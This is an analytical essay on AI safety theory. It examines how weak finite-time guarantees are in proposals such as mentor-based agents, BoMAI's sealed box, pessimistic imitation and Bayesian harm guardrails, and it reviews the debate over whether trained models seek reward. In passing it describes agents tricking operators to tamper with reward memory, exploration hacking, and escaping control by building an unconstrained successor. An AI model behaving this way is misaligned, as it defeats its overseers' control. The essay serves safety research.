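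The proof needs the "No Heaven" assumption that the real environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever. An agent that found such a way could safely stop exploring, because nothing could be better. The assumption seems mild, and the result holds without it for the three main asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, because they explore enough.

Researchers still pursue this goal. Kim and Lee (2026) prove in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that a new design gets within ε of optimal in the limit. The argument about heaven would extend to this kind of guarantee if the guarantee covers the imaginary environments and real rewards stay more than ε below the maximum.

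The destruction theorem is also a result about the limit, so it can mislead in the same way as the guarantees it is used to criticise. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, about 693 attempts cut its chance of survival to a half. But the theorem puts no limit on the time between attempts. If they came at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the 693rd would come at step 10⁶⁹³. "Incapacitated" can also describe an agent in a laboratory where nothing can hurt it. The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality is not evidence of safety, and that an agent which achieves it has to take risks that a sensible person would refuse, but it doesn't imply that a particular agent will destroy itself in any given period.

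AIXI, which can stop exploring too early, looks more reasonable from this perspective. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other gives nothing until some unknown date, if ever, and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the uncertain action is worth trying at the start. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward is about 99 per cent, and the agent should expect to lose more reward than it gains by trying again. Stopping is then reasonable, even though the agent may miss a large reward.

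Their own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that the probability of handing over tends to zero, and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Neither result gives a rate of convergence. Mentee can also fall into a trap while acting on its own, if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

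In the experiment, the agents moved around a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards of 1, while others were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. This shows that the danger can appear within an ordinary run and that even a mentor with little skill can help, although this one knew exactly where the traps were.

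### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy gives a regret bound with a rate for environments with traps, and measures regret from the start. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is best in the long term. It can otherwise perform poorly.

The agent has a list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. From time to time it picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The agent drops hypotheses that become too improbable, so it has a small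 risk of dropping the true one and then entering a trap.

As a fraction of the maximum possible discounted reward, the agent's regret is less than

C·[N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + A)·(t + 1)·(1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor and C is an unspecified constant. The quantity t is roughly the cost of a recoverable mistake, measured in steps of full reward. The agent's planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the bound tends to zero as the horizon grows. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon. A post on an earlier form of this analysis, *more precise regret bound for drl*, notes that the multiplicative constant could be made explicit too.

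We can use this formula to estimate when the guarantee becomes useful. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, t = 9 and C = 1, the bound is vacuous until the horizon reaches about 460 million steps, and it falls to 0.1 at 4.6 trillion. With 1,000 hypotheses, which is still a short list of ways the world might be, it is vacuous up to about 10²¹ steps. Even a regret of 0.1 is compatible with a 10 per cent chance of falling straight into a trap with zero reward. Kosoy's result is valuable because it proves that a little help makes learning possible in a world with traps, which Heaven or Hell shows is impossible for an agent on its own, but it doesn't yet provide a useful guarantee for any agent that someone might build.

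### Making the total risk shrink

A small average risk isn't enough if the aim is to avoid even one catastrophe. Suppose an agent takes T = 1,000,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk per step is only 1/√T, but the chance of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe is about e^(−1000).

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore aim for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret over a run tends to zero as the run's planned length grows. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. The agent never sees these probabilities. It can only ask a mentor what to do, and it should ask on a smaller fraction of steps as the planned run gets longer.

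The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations, so Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". Suppose the mentor recommended an action in situation s′. Under this assumption, taking that action in situation s and doing what the mentor would do in s give probabilities of avoiding catastrophe that differ by at most L times the distance between s and s′. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails when distance is just the difference in size, and the agent needs a description of the X-ray that puts the two cases far apart.

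Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that interval is divided into many small sections, each with its own safe action. The agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked the mentor. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million inputs, L is 1, and the agent asks about very few inputs. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after half a million wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 4 in a million. The mentor runs no risk because it knows every safe action.

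The positive result also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where no mistake is fatal. The agent's total regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help then both tend to zero. The guarantee limits only the risk the agent adds to the mentor's own, so it is only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

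The 2024 paper considers only how to avoid catastrophe, and leaves open whether an agent can also earn high reward when its actions permanently change the world. Plaut and colleagues answered that question in 2025 with a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

The construction starts with an ordinary algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's choices when it sees all of them. The first reduction lets it see only a random sample of those choices. With k expected queries in T steps, it makes at most about T/k times as many wrong predictions as it would over k steps with full feedback.

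The second reduction adds a rule for unfamiliar situations. The agent acts on a prediction only if the mentor has already recommended the same action in a situation within distance r of the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. By local generalization, each wrong prediction then adds at most L·r to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most L·r times the number of wrong predictions.

The third reduction turns a subconstant bound on extra risk into a sublinear bound on regret. When a mistake sends the agent down a worse path, the agent loses at most the reward for the rest of the run, so the bound on lost reward is about T times the bound on extra risk. Regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows its own path, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of nearly T.

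### How long before the bound means anything?

For situations described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of wrong predictions is then of order T^(1/(2n+2))·log T, and multiplying by r gives a total extra risk of order

T^(−1/(2n+2))·log T.

The full bound also contains L, a measure of how complicated the mentor's policy might be, and a term for how unpredictable the situations are. If the other factors are set to 1 and the logarithm is natural, the bound behaves like this:

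| n | Bound rises until T is about | Highest value | Falls below 1 at T of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1.5 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.2 | 24 million |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2.9 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 3.6 billion | 8.1 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁸⁷ | 74 | 10⁶⁴⁰ |

If the mentor is perfectly safe, the total extra risk is an upper limit on the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. For n = 10, the bound grows for the first 3.6 billion steps and stays above 1 until about 10⁴⁴ steps. At a billion decisions a second, that many steps would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent, T has to exceed 10⁹⁵. Moreover, n = 10 means describing a situation with only ten numbers, while a small photograph takes thousands.

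These figures show only that the bound is weak. The algorithm's real risk could be tiny. An agent that asks the mentor at every step has no regret, and this algorithm stays fairly close to doing that for a long time. Over a billion steps with n = 10, it asks at random on about 39 per cent of steps, and it also asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar. When it acts alone, it imitates advice from a situation no more than about 0.15 away. But it needs a lot of supervision, since the random queries alone don't fall to 1 per cent of steps until T is 10⁴⁴.

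Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. An initial set of recorded examples could greatly improve the bounds, because the agent wouldn't have to ask questions across the whole space of situations. The algorithm also needs to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and nobody can do that yet. I think that requirement is a bigger obstacle than the exponent. Better data could make the bound useful in a particular application, but there's no reason to believe the bound if the detector misses even one dangerous novelty.

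### Safety from the first step

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the safety guarantee separate from the regret bound. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal prior allows for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of large losses. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them.

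Let E be an event that a program of K(E) bits can recognise. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), the agent, when acting on its own, never causes E before a mentor does. This holds from the first step, not only in the limit. But C depends on the reference machine, and each extra bit in C doubles the L required.

A large L also weakens the performance guarantee, which bounds the sum of the squared amounts by which the agent's expected future reward falls short of the best mentor's, both measured from the agent's current situation. One term in the bound is 6(L + 1)²·T^(2/3). Since the sum can't exceed T, the bound is vacuous until T exceeds about 216·L⁶. That is about 3 × 10³⁸ steps if K(E) + C is 20 bits, and about 10¹⁸³ if it is 100 bits.

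Handovers to the mentors also become rare only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mentors are in control about 70 per cent of the time around step one million and 26 per cent around step one billion under the theorem's schedule. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent isn't computable, that it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Still, their safety result doesn't rely on low regret, which seems to me the right way to design such a proof.

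### Caution without a mentor

When no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to do nothing. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that learns when it is safe to follow a fixed policy and when to abstain. Its regret is sublinear if its inputs come from a fixed distribution, although the bound again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to begin exploring, and sublinear regret is impossible.

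Caution can also increase regret. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a bandit problem with two options, in which the world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the option that usually gives the higher reward sometimes gives a loss of 1,000. Bayesian agents whose prior wrongly treated the world as mostly safe kept choosing that option and had high rates of catastrophe. An infra-Bayesian agent, which does not assign a probability to the world being risky and guards against the worse case, was more robust. But in a setting that was in fact fairly safe, it had substantially higher regret than the Bayesian agents. A developer who tested the agents only in that setting and picked the one with the lowest regret would have rejected the infra-Bayesian agent.

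## If an agent becomes safe in the limit, what can be said about the time before?

Regret bounds limit only how much reward an agent loses, so a safety argument that uses one must also show that a disaster would greatly reduce the agent's reward. Some theorems avoid this step by proving a safety property directly, such as that an agent stops seeking power or that a guardrail never underestimates a risk. But many of these theorems prove only that the property holds eventually, and a capable agent may need only one opportunity before then to cause a disaster.

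### An agent with no use for the outside world

An agent that maximises reward has an incentive to take control of whatever supplies the reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent without this incentive. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types in observations and rewards. It works in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward for the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. BoMAI's rewards for an episode are therefore fixed before its messages can affect the outside world, so gaining power there would not increase them. The room must let no information out, and the proposed design is a glass box inside layers of near-vacuum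 and concrete, with explosives that go off if a vacuum leaks.

BoMAI has a prior over world-models and another over the possible policies of a human mentor. A world-model is a program that predicts observations and rewards from BoMAI's actions. In most episodes, BoMAI follows the best plan according to its single most probable world-model. In the others, it explores by letting the mentor choose every action. The probability of exploring is proportional to how much it expects to learn, up to a maximum of 1. If the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight, the exploration probability tends to zero and BoMAI eventually gets at least about as much reward as the mentor would.

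Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their argument from the sealed room. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and two world-models might fit everything it has seen. In one, the reward is whatever the operator typed, and in the other, it is whatever the computer's memory ends up holding. The two models predict the same data until somebody tampers with the memory. But an agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting some process that altered the memory after the door opened.

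Cohen and colleagues address this with a prior that penalises memory. Each world-model can use only ℓ memory cells during an episode but has unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, for a chosen β between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world stands still until the episode ends has little to keep track of. A model in which BoMAI's messages affect its rewards by changing the outside world has to track both the world and the room. Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model of this second kind needs more memory than the true one. Under that assumption, the probability that BoMAI's most probable model is eventually always benign tends to 1 as β tends to 0. A model is benign if an episode's rewards don't depend on the outside effects of BoMAI's actions.

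The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Across ten simulated control tasks, successful neural networks tended to be wider when the task had more state variables. But for two walking tasks with 24 variables each, the network widths were 400 and 1,600. The assumption is about how a system compares with a larger one that contains it, and Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on that.

### What happens in the meantime

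The theorem does not specify when the last episode in which BoMAI's model is not benign will occur, and the proof suggests that a high probability of eventual safety could mean slow learning. Suppose a model's prior weight is β^ℓ times a simplicity weight, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses, and the true model's simplicity weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The proof bounds the probability of failure at about β·2¹⁰⁰, so keeping this bound below 0.1 per cent requires a β of about 10⁻³³. Each memory cell then reduces a model's prior weight as much as 110 extra bits of program would. Even if the true model needs only 1,000 cells (125 bytes) to track the room and the person in it, its prior weight is about 10⁻³³⁰⁰⁰.

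The expected sum of BoMAI's squared exploration probabilities is at most a constant times the entropy of the prior, divided by the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. A smaller β improves the eventual guarantee, but it also lowers the true environment's prior weight and so loosens the bound on how much BoMAI explores first.

The operators couldn't safely take a low exploration rate as a sign that the dangerous period was over. The proof relates the rate to the accuracy of BoMAI's predictions through z, the lowest probability that BoMAI ever gives to the truth, and nobody knows z. If z is 0.001 and the exploration constant is 1, the proof allows a rate of about one episode in 47 billion while the model's probability for some course of events is still off by 0.5.

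Cohen and colleagues write that they can "only offer informal claims" about the period before BoMAI is almost certainly unambitious. One claim is that an agent doesn't become unambitious by accident, so whatever makes it unambitious is probably at work throughout its life. The design gives this claim some support that a limit alone can't, because the sealed room and the memory penalty are there from the first episode. But the memory assumption covers only accurate models, and early on the most probable model may be small, inaccurate and not benign.

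"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" makes a more concrete claim about the order in which BoMAI learns things. BoMAI should soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, because the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. It should take much longer to learn enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, because it never sees that world directly. The demonstrations show that any steps left when the door opens earn nothing, but they don't rule out a model in which somebody could later alter the stored rewards, because that model predicts the same thing.

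Safety in the early period therefore depends mostly on BoMAI's ignorance, which may not last. Cohen and colleagues hope that BoMAI will learn enough from what the operator types to propose groundbreaking medical research. A system built from a language model would know a lot about the outside world before its first episode.

### Cosmic rays and probability 1

Cohen's forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* considers an agent that correctly learns what humanity wants from the evidence it sees. Some finite sequence of observations would presumably convince the agent that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and they have a positive probability of writing exactly that sequence. The probability that the agent stays safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than 1. The agent is presumably still safe in the limit, because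 the long-run fraction of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner could handle. Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, but he asked whether designers could aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety.

The example mainly shows that safety with probability 1 is the wrong target. Suppose the fatal sequence takes 1,000 flipped bits, and each has an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping at the right moment. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰. This agent still fails a test that requires lifetime safety with probability 1. A test of asymptotic safety, however, would pass an agent that causes 10³⁰ disasters and then stops.

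One commenter objected to the post's title, because a lack of better theorems about value learning doesn't show that none exist, and suggested looking for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound. Such a bound would guarantee that by time T the agent is within ε of the best possible performance, except with some small probability δ. In the simplest textbook case, a learner sees independent examples and picks any rule that fits them all from a set of N rules, one of which is correct. After (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, the chance that its rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most δ. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that takes about 70,000 examples.

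An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so the examples it learns from aren't independent. One commenter doubted that anything better than asymptotic optimality was possible in general environments, but expected finite-time bounds for environments with a finite list of states. Another participant pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, which has a regret bound if an advisor never enters a trap, and suggested assuming a baseline policy that never takes the agent so far from the best path that it can't return. Somebody objected that this is usually impossible in the real world, and the answer was that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences. That is true, but a safety guarantee also has to cover the exceptions.

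### When the truth starts out unlikely

In the textbook example, adding one more bit to the description of the correct rule doubles N but requires only 69 more examples. For a cautious agent that faces the same uncertainty, one more bit can double the amount of learning required.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse how often the pessimistic imitator has to ask the demonstrator for help because its credible models disagree. Let w be the prior weight of the true model. A model counts as credible if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models that are at least as probable, itself included. If p_t is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of p_t³ over all time is at most

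A·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of actions. To keep the probability of losing the true model below δ, α has to be about δ·w, and the bound becomes roughly 24·A/(δ³w⁴).

If the true model has a description length of K bits, so that w = 2^(−K), the bound grows as 2^(4K), and each extra bit multiplies it by 16. With two actions, δ = 0.01 and K = 100, the bound is about 10¹²⁸. By comparison, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about K mistakes on a deterministic sequence.

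A simple case shows why caution can require so many queries. Suppose there are N equally probable models of the demonstrator, one of which is true, and each of the others differs from it at a single step, which is different for each model. A predictor that takes a majority vote is always right if N is more than a few. The pessimistic imitator has to ask whenever any credible model disagrees, so it asks N − 1 times, eliminating one model each time. If N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it never finishes. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether their bound can be improved, so the fourth power may come from the method of proof, but in this case the imitator does need about 1/w queries.

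The agent needs far fewer questions if the wrong models make errors early. When half of the remaining models predict wrongly at each step, 1,000 questions are enough to rule out the wrong ones among 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a period of pure demonstration. But early demonstrations can't eliminate models that match a person perfectly until some unprecedented event, and those may be the models that matter most for safety.

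The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the travel agent. If the models all start with the same weight and α is 10⁻¹⁴, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or on 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 steps that involved a client's request.

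This design is attractive because its main safety property, never doing what the demonstrator would never do, holds from the first step as long as the true model is credible. The huge constant affects how often the imitator asks for help. The guarantee is weaker for events that the demonstrator would cause only rarely. With the toy example's numbers, the bound for such events rules nothing out unless the demonstrator's probability of causing them is below about 10 to the power of −2.7 × 10¹⁹. All these results also require the true model to be on the imitator's list, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

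### A guardrail that works from the start

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail that blocks an action if a credible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of causing harm. One of the paper's two versions of the result assumes that observations are independent. The guardrail can then rely on a single cautious theory, the one with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. After some time N, this theory never predicts less harm than the true theory does, but N is unknown.

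The second version allows observations to depend on each other, and its guarantee holds from the first step. The guardrail takes the highest estimate of harm from a set of credible theories. If α is less than δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate never falls below the true theory's. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's current weight is never expected to rise, like the price of a share that offers no expected profit. Such a price has at most a chance δ of ever rising by a factor of 1/δ, because otherwise an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and profit on average. So the true theory's weight has at most a chance δ of ever falling to δ·w.

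This approach also helps with BoMAI's memory problem. A theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data can't tell them apart. BoMAI has to pick one world-model, but a guardrail with a small enough α probably keeps both theories. It can then block the first attempt at tampering, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem with ten options and 1,024 possible theories, in which too high a payoff made the machine explode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often died. The guarantee is vacuous once α exceeds 1/1,024, but even with a large α, the guardrail on average overestimated harm much more often than the guarantee required. This average is misleading because,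 when an action had a 50 per cent chance of causing harm, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

A practical guardrail would probably use a neural network to approximate the Bayesian calculation. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider such a network. If training succeeded perfectly, the network would match the ideal Bayesian predictor, and it would be safe if that predictor were. But training might pass through dangerous networks on the way, so they also prove a bound for every training step:

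probability that the network is dangerous ≤ C·R.

Networks are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any group before training, when the networks are random. C is the most that training can multiply this fraction by. The proof is short, and the theorem requires only that C be finite. If R is one in a million and C is a million, the bound is vacuous. In practice, no one can calculate either number directly.

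Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a network for the effects of its predictions. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the network checks a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If each error has an independent probability of 1 per cent, the fraction of networks that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the estimate of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends on it. The same network makes every judgement, so a single mistaken idea of what counts as manipulation could produce all 10,000 errors. If the errors always occurred together, the fraction would be 1 in 100.

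Researchers could show that a proposed value of R was too low by finding many dangerous networks in one group, but finding none wouldn't prove the value correct. The bound also defines danger by the ideal predictor's own estimate of harm. The claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of data and computation.

### Logical induction

The 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it can be uncertain about it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must meet a single criterion, roughly that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

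This criterion implies, among other things, that the probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The algorithm also learns patterns long before it could check them. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the probability of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if proving it would take much longer than n days. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the probability that the nth digit is a 7 tends to 10 per cent.

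Consistency in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. A reasoner could meet it while assigning 100 per cent probability to each of two contradictory claims about a program's output, right up to the day it ran the program. The trading criterion excludes habitual mistakes of this kind but doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. A trader can make only a finite profit from a finite number of days with bad prices, so the criterion would still hold if the first 10³⁰ days of prices were nonsense.

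Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge "poor convergence bounds" and describe the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". No program can compute a general rate of convergence for individual statements. If a program could calculate, for any statement, a day after which its price stays within 0.25 of its limit, the price on that day would show whether it was heading for 1 or 0. That would separate all the provable statements of arithmetic from all the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

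### Philosophers on the long run

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction without assuming that the future resembles the past. His rule estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far, so if 600 of 1,000 coin tosses have come up heads, the estimate is 0.6. If the frequency has a limit, its estimate eventually gets as close to the limit as we like. If the frequency has no limit, no method can find one. Reichenbach concluded that we have nothing to lose by using the rule.

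Reichenbach's former student Wesley Salmon objected that the same defence works for infinitely many other rules. One of them adds 0.3 to the observed frequency for the first million tosses and follows Reichenbach's rule after that. It converges whenever Reichenbach's rule does, but after 1,000 tosses its estimate is 0.9, while his is 0.6. Reichenbach knew about such rivals and preferred his own rule for its simplicity. Salmon wanted a better reason, and proposed that the estimates for all possible outcomes must add up to 1 and must not depend on the language that describes them. The first condition rules out adding 0.3 to every frequency. But a rule that uses only the latter half of the observations meets both conditions and also converges.

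David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a Bayesian convergence theorem in 1962. Suppose two people start with different probabilities but agree on which events have probability zero. Each is then certain that, as they see the same data, their predictions about the whole future will become arbitrarily close. John Earman complained in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that this doesn't explain agreement among scientists, because they have only finite evidence and the theorem doesn't cover the short run. He also pointed out that the sequences of data on which the two people's opinions fail to merge have probability zero only according to those two people's own probabilities.

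In 2013 Gordon Belot argued that such convergence theorems make Bayesians overconfident. In his example, a Bayesian sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and wonders whether it will eventually be all 0s. If the Bayesian is open-minded, then at any point some further run of digits would raise their probability for this above one half, and another would lower it below. If the sequence alternates between such runs, their probability keeps crossing one half forever. Belot showed that the sequences on which an open-minded Bayesian fails are typical in a standard topological sense, yet the Bayesian assigns probability zero to meeting one.

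Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the certainty comes from an optional assumption, countable additivity. This requires the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without it, a person can believe in a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but one of them is sure to win. Suppose this person thinks a sequence is equally likely to be all zeros or to have its first 1 on a day chosen by such a lottery. They accept a 50 per cent chance that they will never learn the truth, so they aren't overconfident. But they learn nothing from a million zeros in a row, because that run has probability one under both hypotheses.

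## Do theorems about optimal policies describe trained models?

When people treat a trained model as if it had found an optimal policy, one that gets the most reward, they are often relying on reinforcement learning's convergence theorems without saying so. Because optimal policies are much easier to reason about than neural networks, several well-known arguments about AI risk work out what an optimal policy would do and apply the answer to trained systems.

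### What convergence requires

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Each entry estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action in that state and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the action just taken part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the next state.

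Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, with finitely many states and bounded rewards, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under two conditions. First, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Second, the step sizes, which are the fractions by which entries move toward their new estimates, must sum to infinity so that the algorithm can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum so that random noise averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the second condition.

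The theorem gives no rate of convergence. In an environment with one state, one action and no reward, the correct entry is 0. If the entry starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the step sizes are 1/t, the entry after t steps is about t^(−0.01). It takes about 10³⁰ steps to fall to a half and about 10¹⁰⁰ to fall to a tenth. A constant step size of 0.1 violates the theorem's second condition, but the entry falls to a tenth in about 2,300 steps. Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour proved in 2003 that with step sizes of 1/t, the time needed can grow exponentially with the planning horizon. With step sizes that shrink more slowly, the time grows polynomially.

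Training a large model doesn't come close to meeting the condition that everything be tried. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a language model has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-token answers to a single question, and a training run that samples a billion of them leaves nearly all untried. A network can still do well, because what it learns from one answer carries over to similar ones. But the proof assumes a separate estimate for every state and action, and Leemon Baird showed in 1995 that when states share parameters, the estimates can grow without bound even in a tiny environment.

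Developers of language models mostly use a different family of algorithms anyway. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, observes that the field still relies on variants of PPO, which dates from around 2016. He attributes this to PPO's successes in games, robotics and language models, and to the lack of an agreed way to tell whether a newer algorithm would do better on the problems people care about. One popular variant, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If only one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, its score is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so GRPO raises its probability strongly. If all 16 fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

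Algorithms of this type also have convergence theorems for small problems, but the time they take to converge depends on the initial policy. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the algorithm follows the exact gradient of expected reward with a step size of 0.1. If the better option starts with a probability of one in a thousand, it takes about 5,000 steps to reach a probability of one half. If it starts at one in a billion, it takes about 5 billion. Each halving of the starting probability doubles the number of steps. A real run has to estimate the gradient from samples, and a one-in-a-billion behaviour has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in ten million samples.

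So training can do no better than the best behaviour the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motives as well as actions, since the reward function evaluates only those that exploration reaches. A capable model might even avoid trying behaviours that training would reinforce. This problem, called exploration hacking, also threatens attempts to train models through debate.

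### The dispute over reward as a target

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner argued that trained agents probably won't care about reward for its own sake. In his account, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that made it do so, which may be about rubbish and bins. The robot would come to pursue reward itself only if computations about reward had already been producing rewarded actions.

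Convergence theorems don't show that a trained agent will seize the button that dispenses its reward, even though doing so might earn the most reward, because they apply only to an agent that has tried seizing it again and again. An agent that can foresee how an experience would change its goals also has a reason to avoid it, much as someone who has never taken heroin may avoid the drug because they know it would make them want more.

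Turner's critics replied that some agents do aim at reward by design. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, learns to predict the rewards that follow from its moves and searches for moves with high predicted value. Ajeya Cotra argued, also in 2022, that a model that understands how its trainers score it will do best by working out what they will score highly, and that training will strengthen this habit whenever the scores differ from what the trainers want. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced planning agent would consider the hypothesis that reward is whatever signal reaches its memory, and would have an incentive to test it. BoMAI's memory penalty was meant to remove this same ambiguity about what counts as reward.

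Even perfect convergence wouldn't settle this dispute. When the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's answers) rewards exactly what the developers intended, a model that aims to score well with the grader gets the same reward as one that aims to do the intended task. Both policies are optimal, so proving that training reaches an optimal policy doesn't show which one it reaches. The two behave differently when the grader is absent or mistaken.

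### Four stages of one training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two kinds of model by changing the models' beliefs about the grader. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They accept Turner's point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward, and wouldn't count such a model as a reward-seeker.

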